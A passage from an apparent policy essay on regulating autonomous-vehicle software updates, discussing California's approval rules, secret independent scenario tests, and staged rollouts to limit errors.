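Regulators could try to separate risky updates from safe ones. A company could slow its cars or close roads to them immediately, but would need approval to add roads or raise speeds. California partly does this. Article 3.8 requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles before a car company can make certain changes to its operating limits. This approach would work well for the move onto freeways, but would not have required approval for the August release, which added no new roads.

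A better requirement for routine updates would be to pass a test on simulated and recorded scenes that an independent body keeps secret from the developers. A computer could run thousands of scenes overnight, so testing would delay a fix by a day instead of two months. The body would have to replace scenes regularly, because a company that submits a release every few weeks can learn from its failures what the test contains.

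Companies can also limit the damage from errors missed before release by giving new software to a few cars first. Suppose an update causes one dangerous error per 1,000 car-days, and the company needs eight weeks to notice the pattern and correct it. In that time, a fleet of 3,000 updated cars would make about 168 such errors, while 150 cars would make about eight. The smaller group would take about a week on average to make its first error, instead of about eight hours, so the company has to wait several weeks before it updates the rest.
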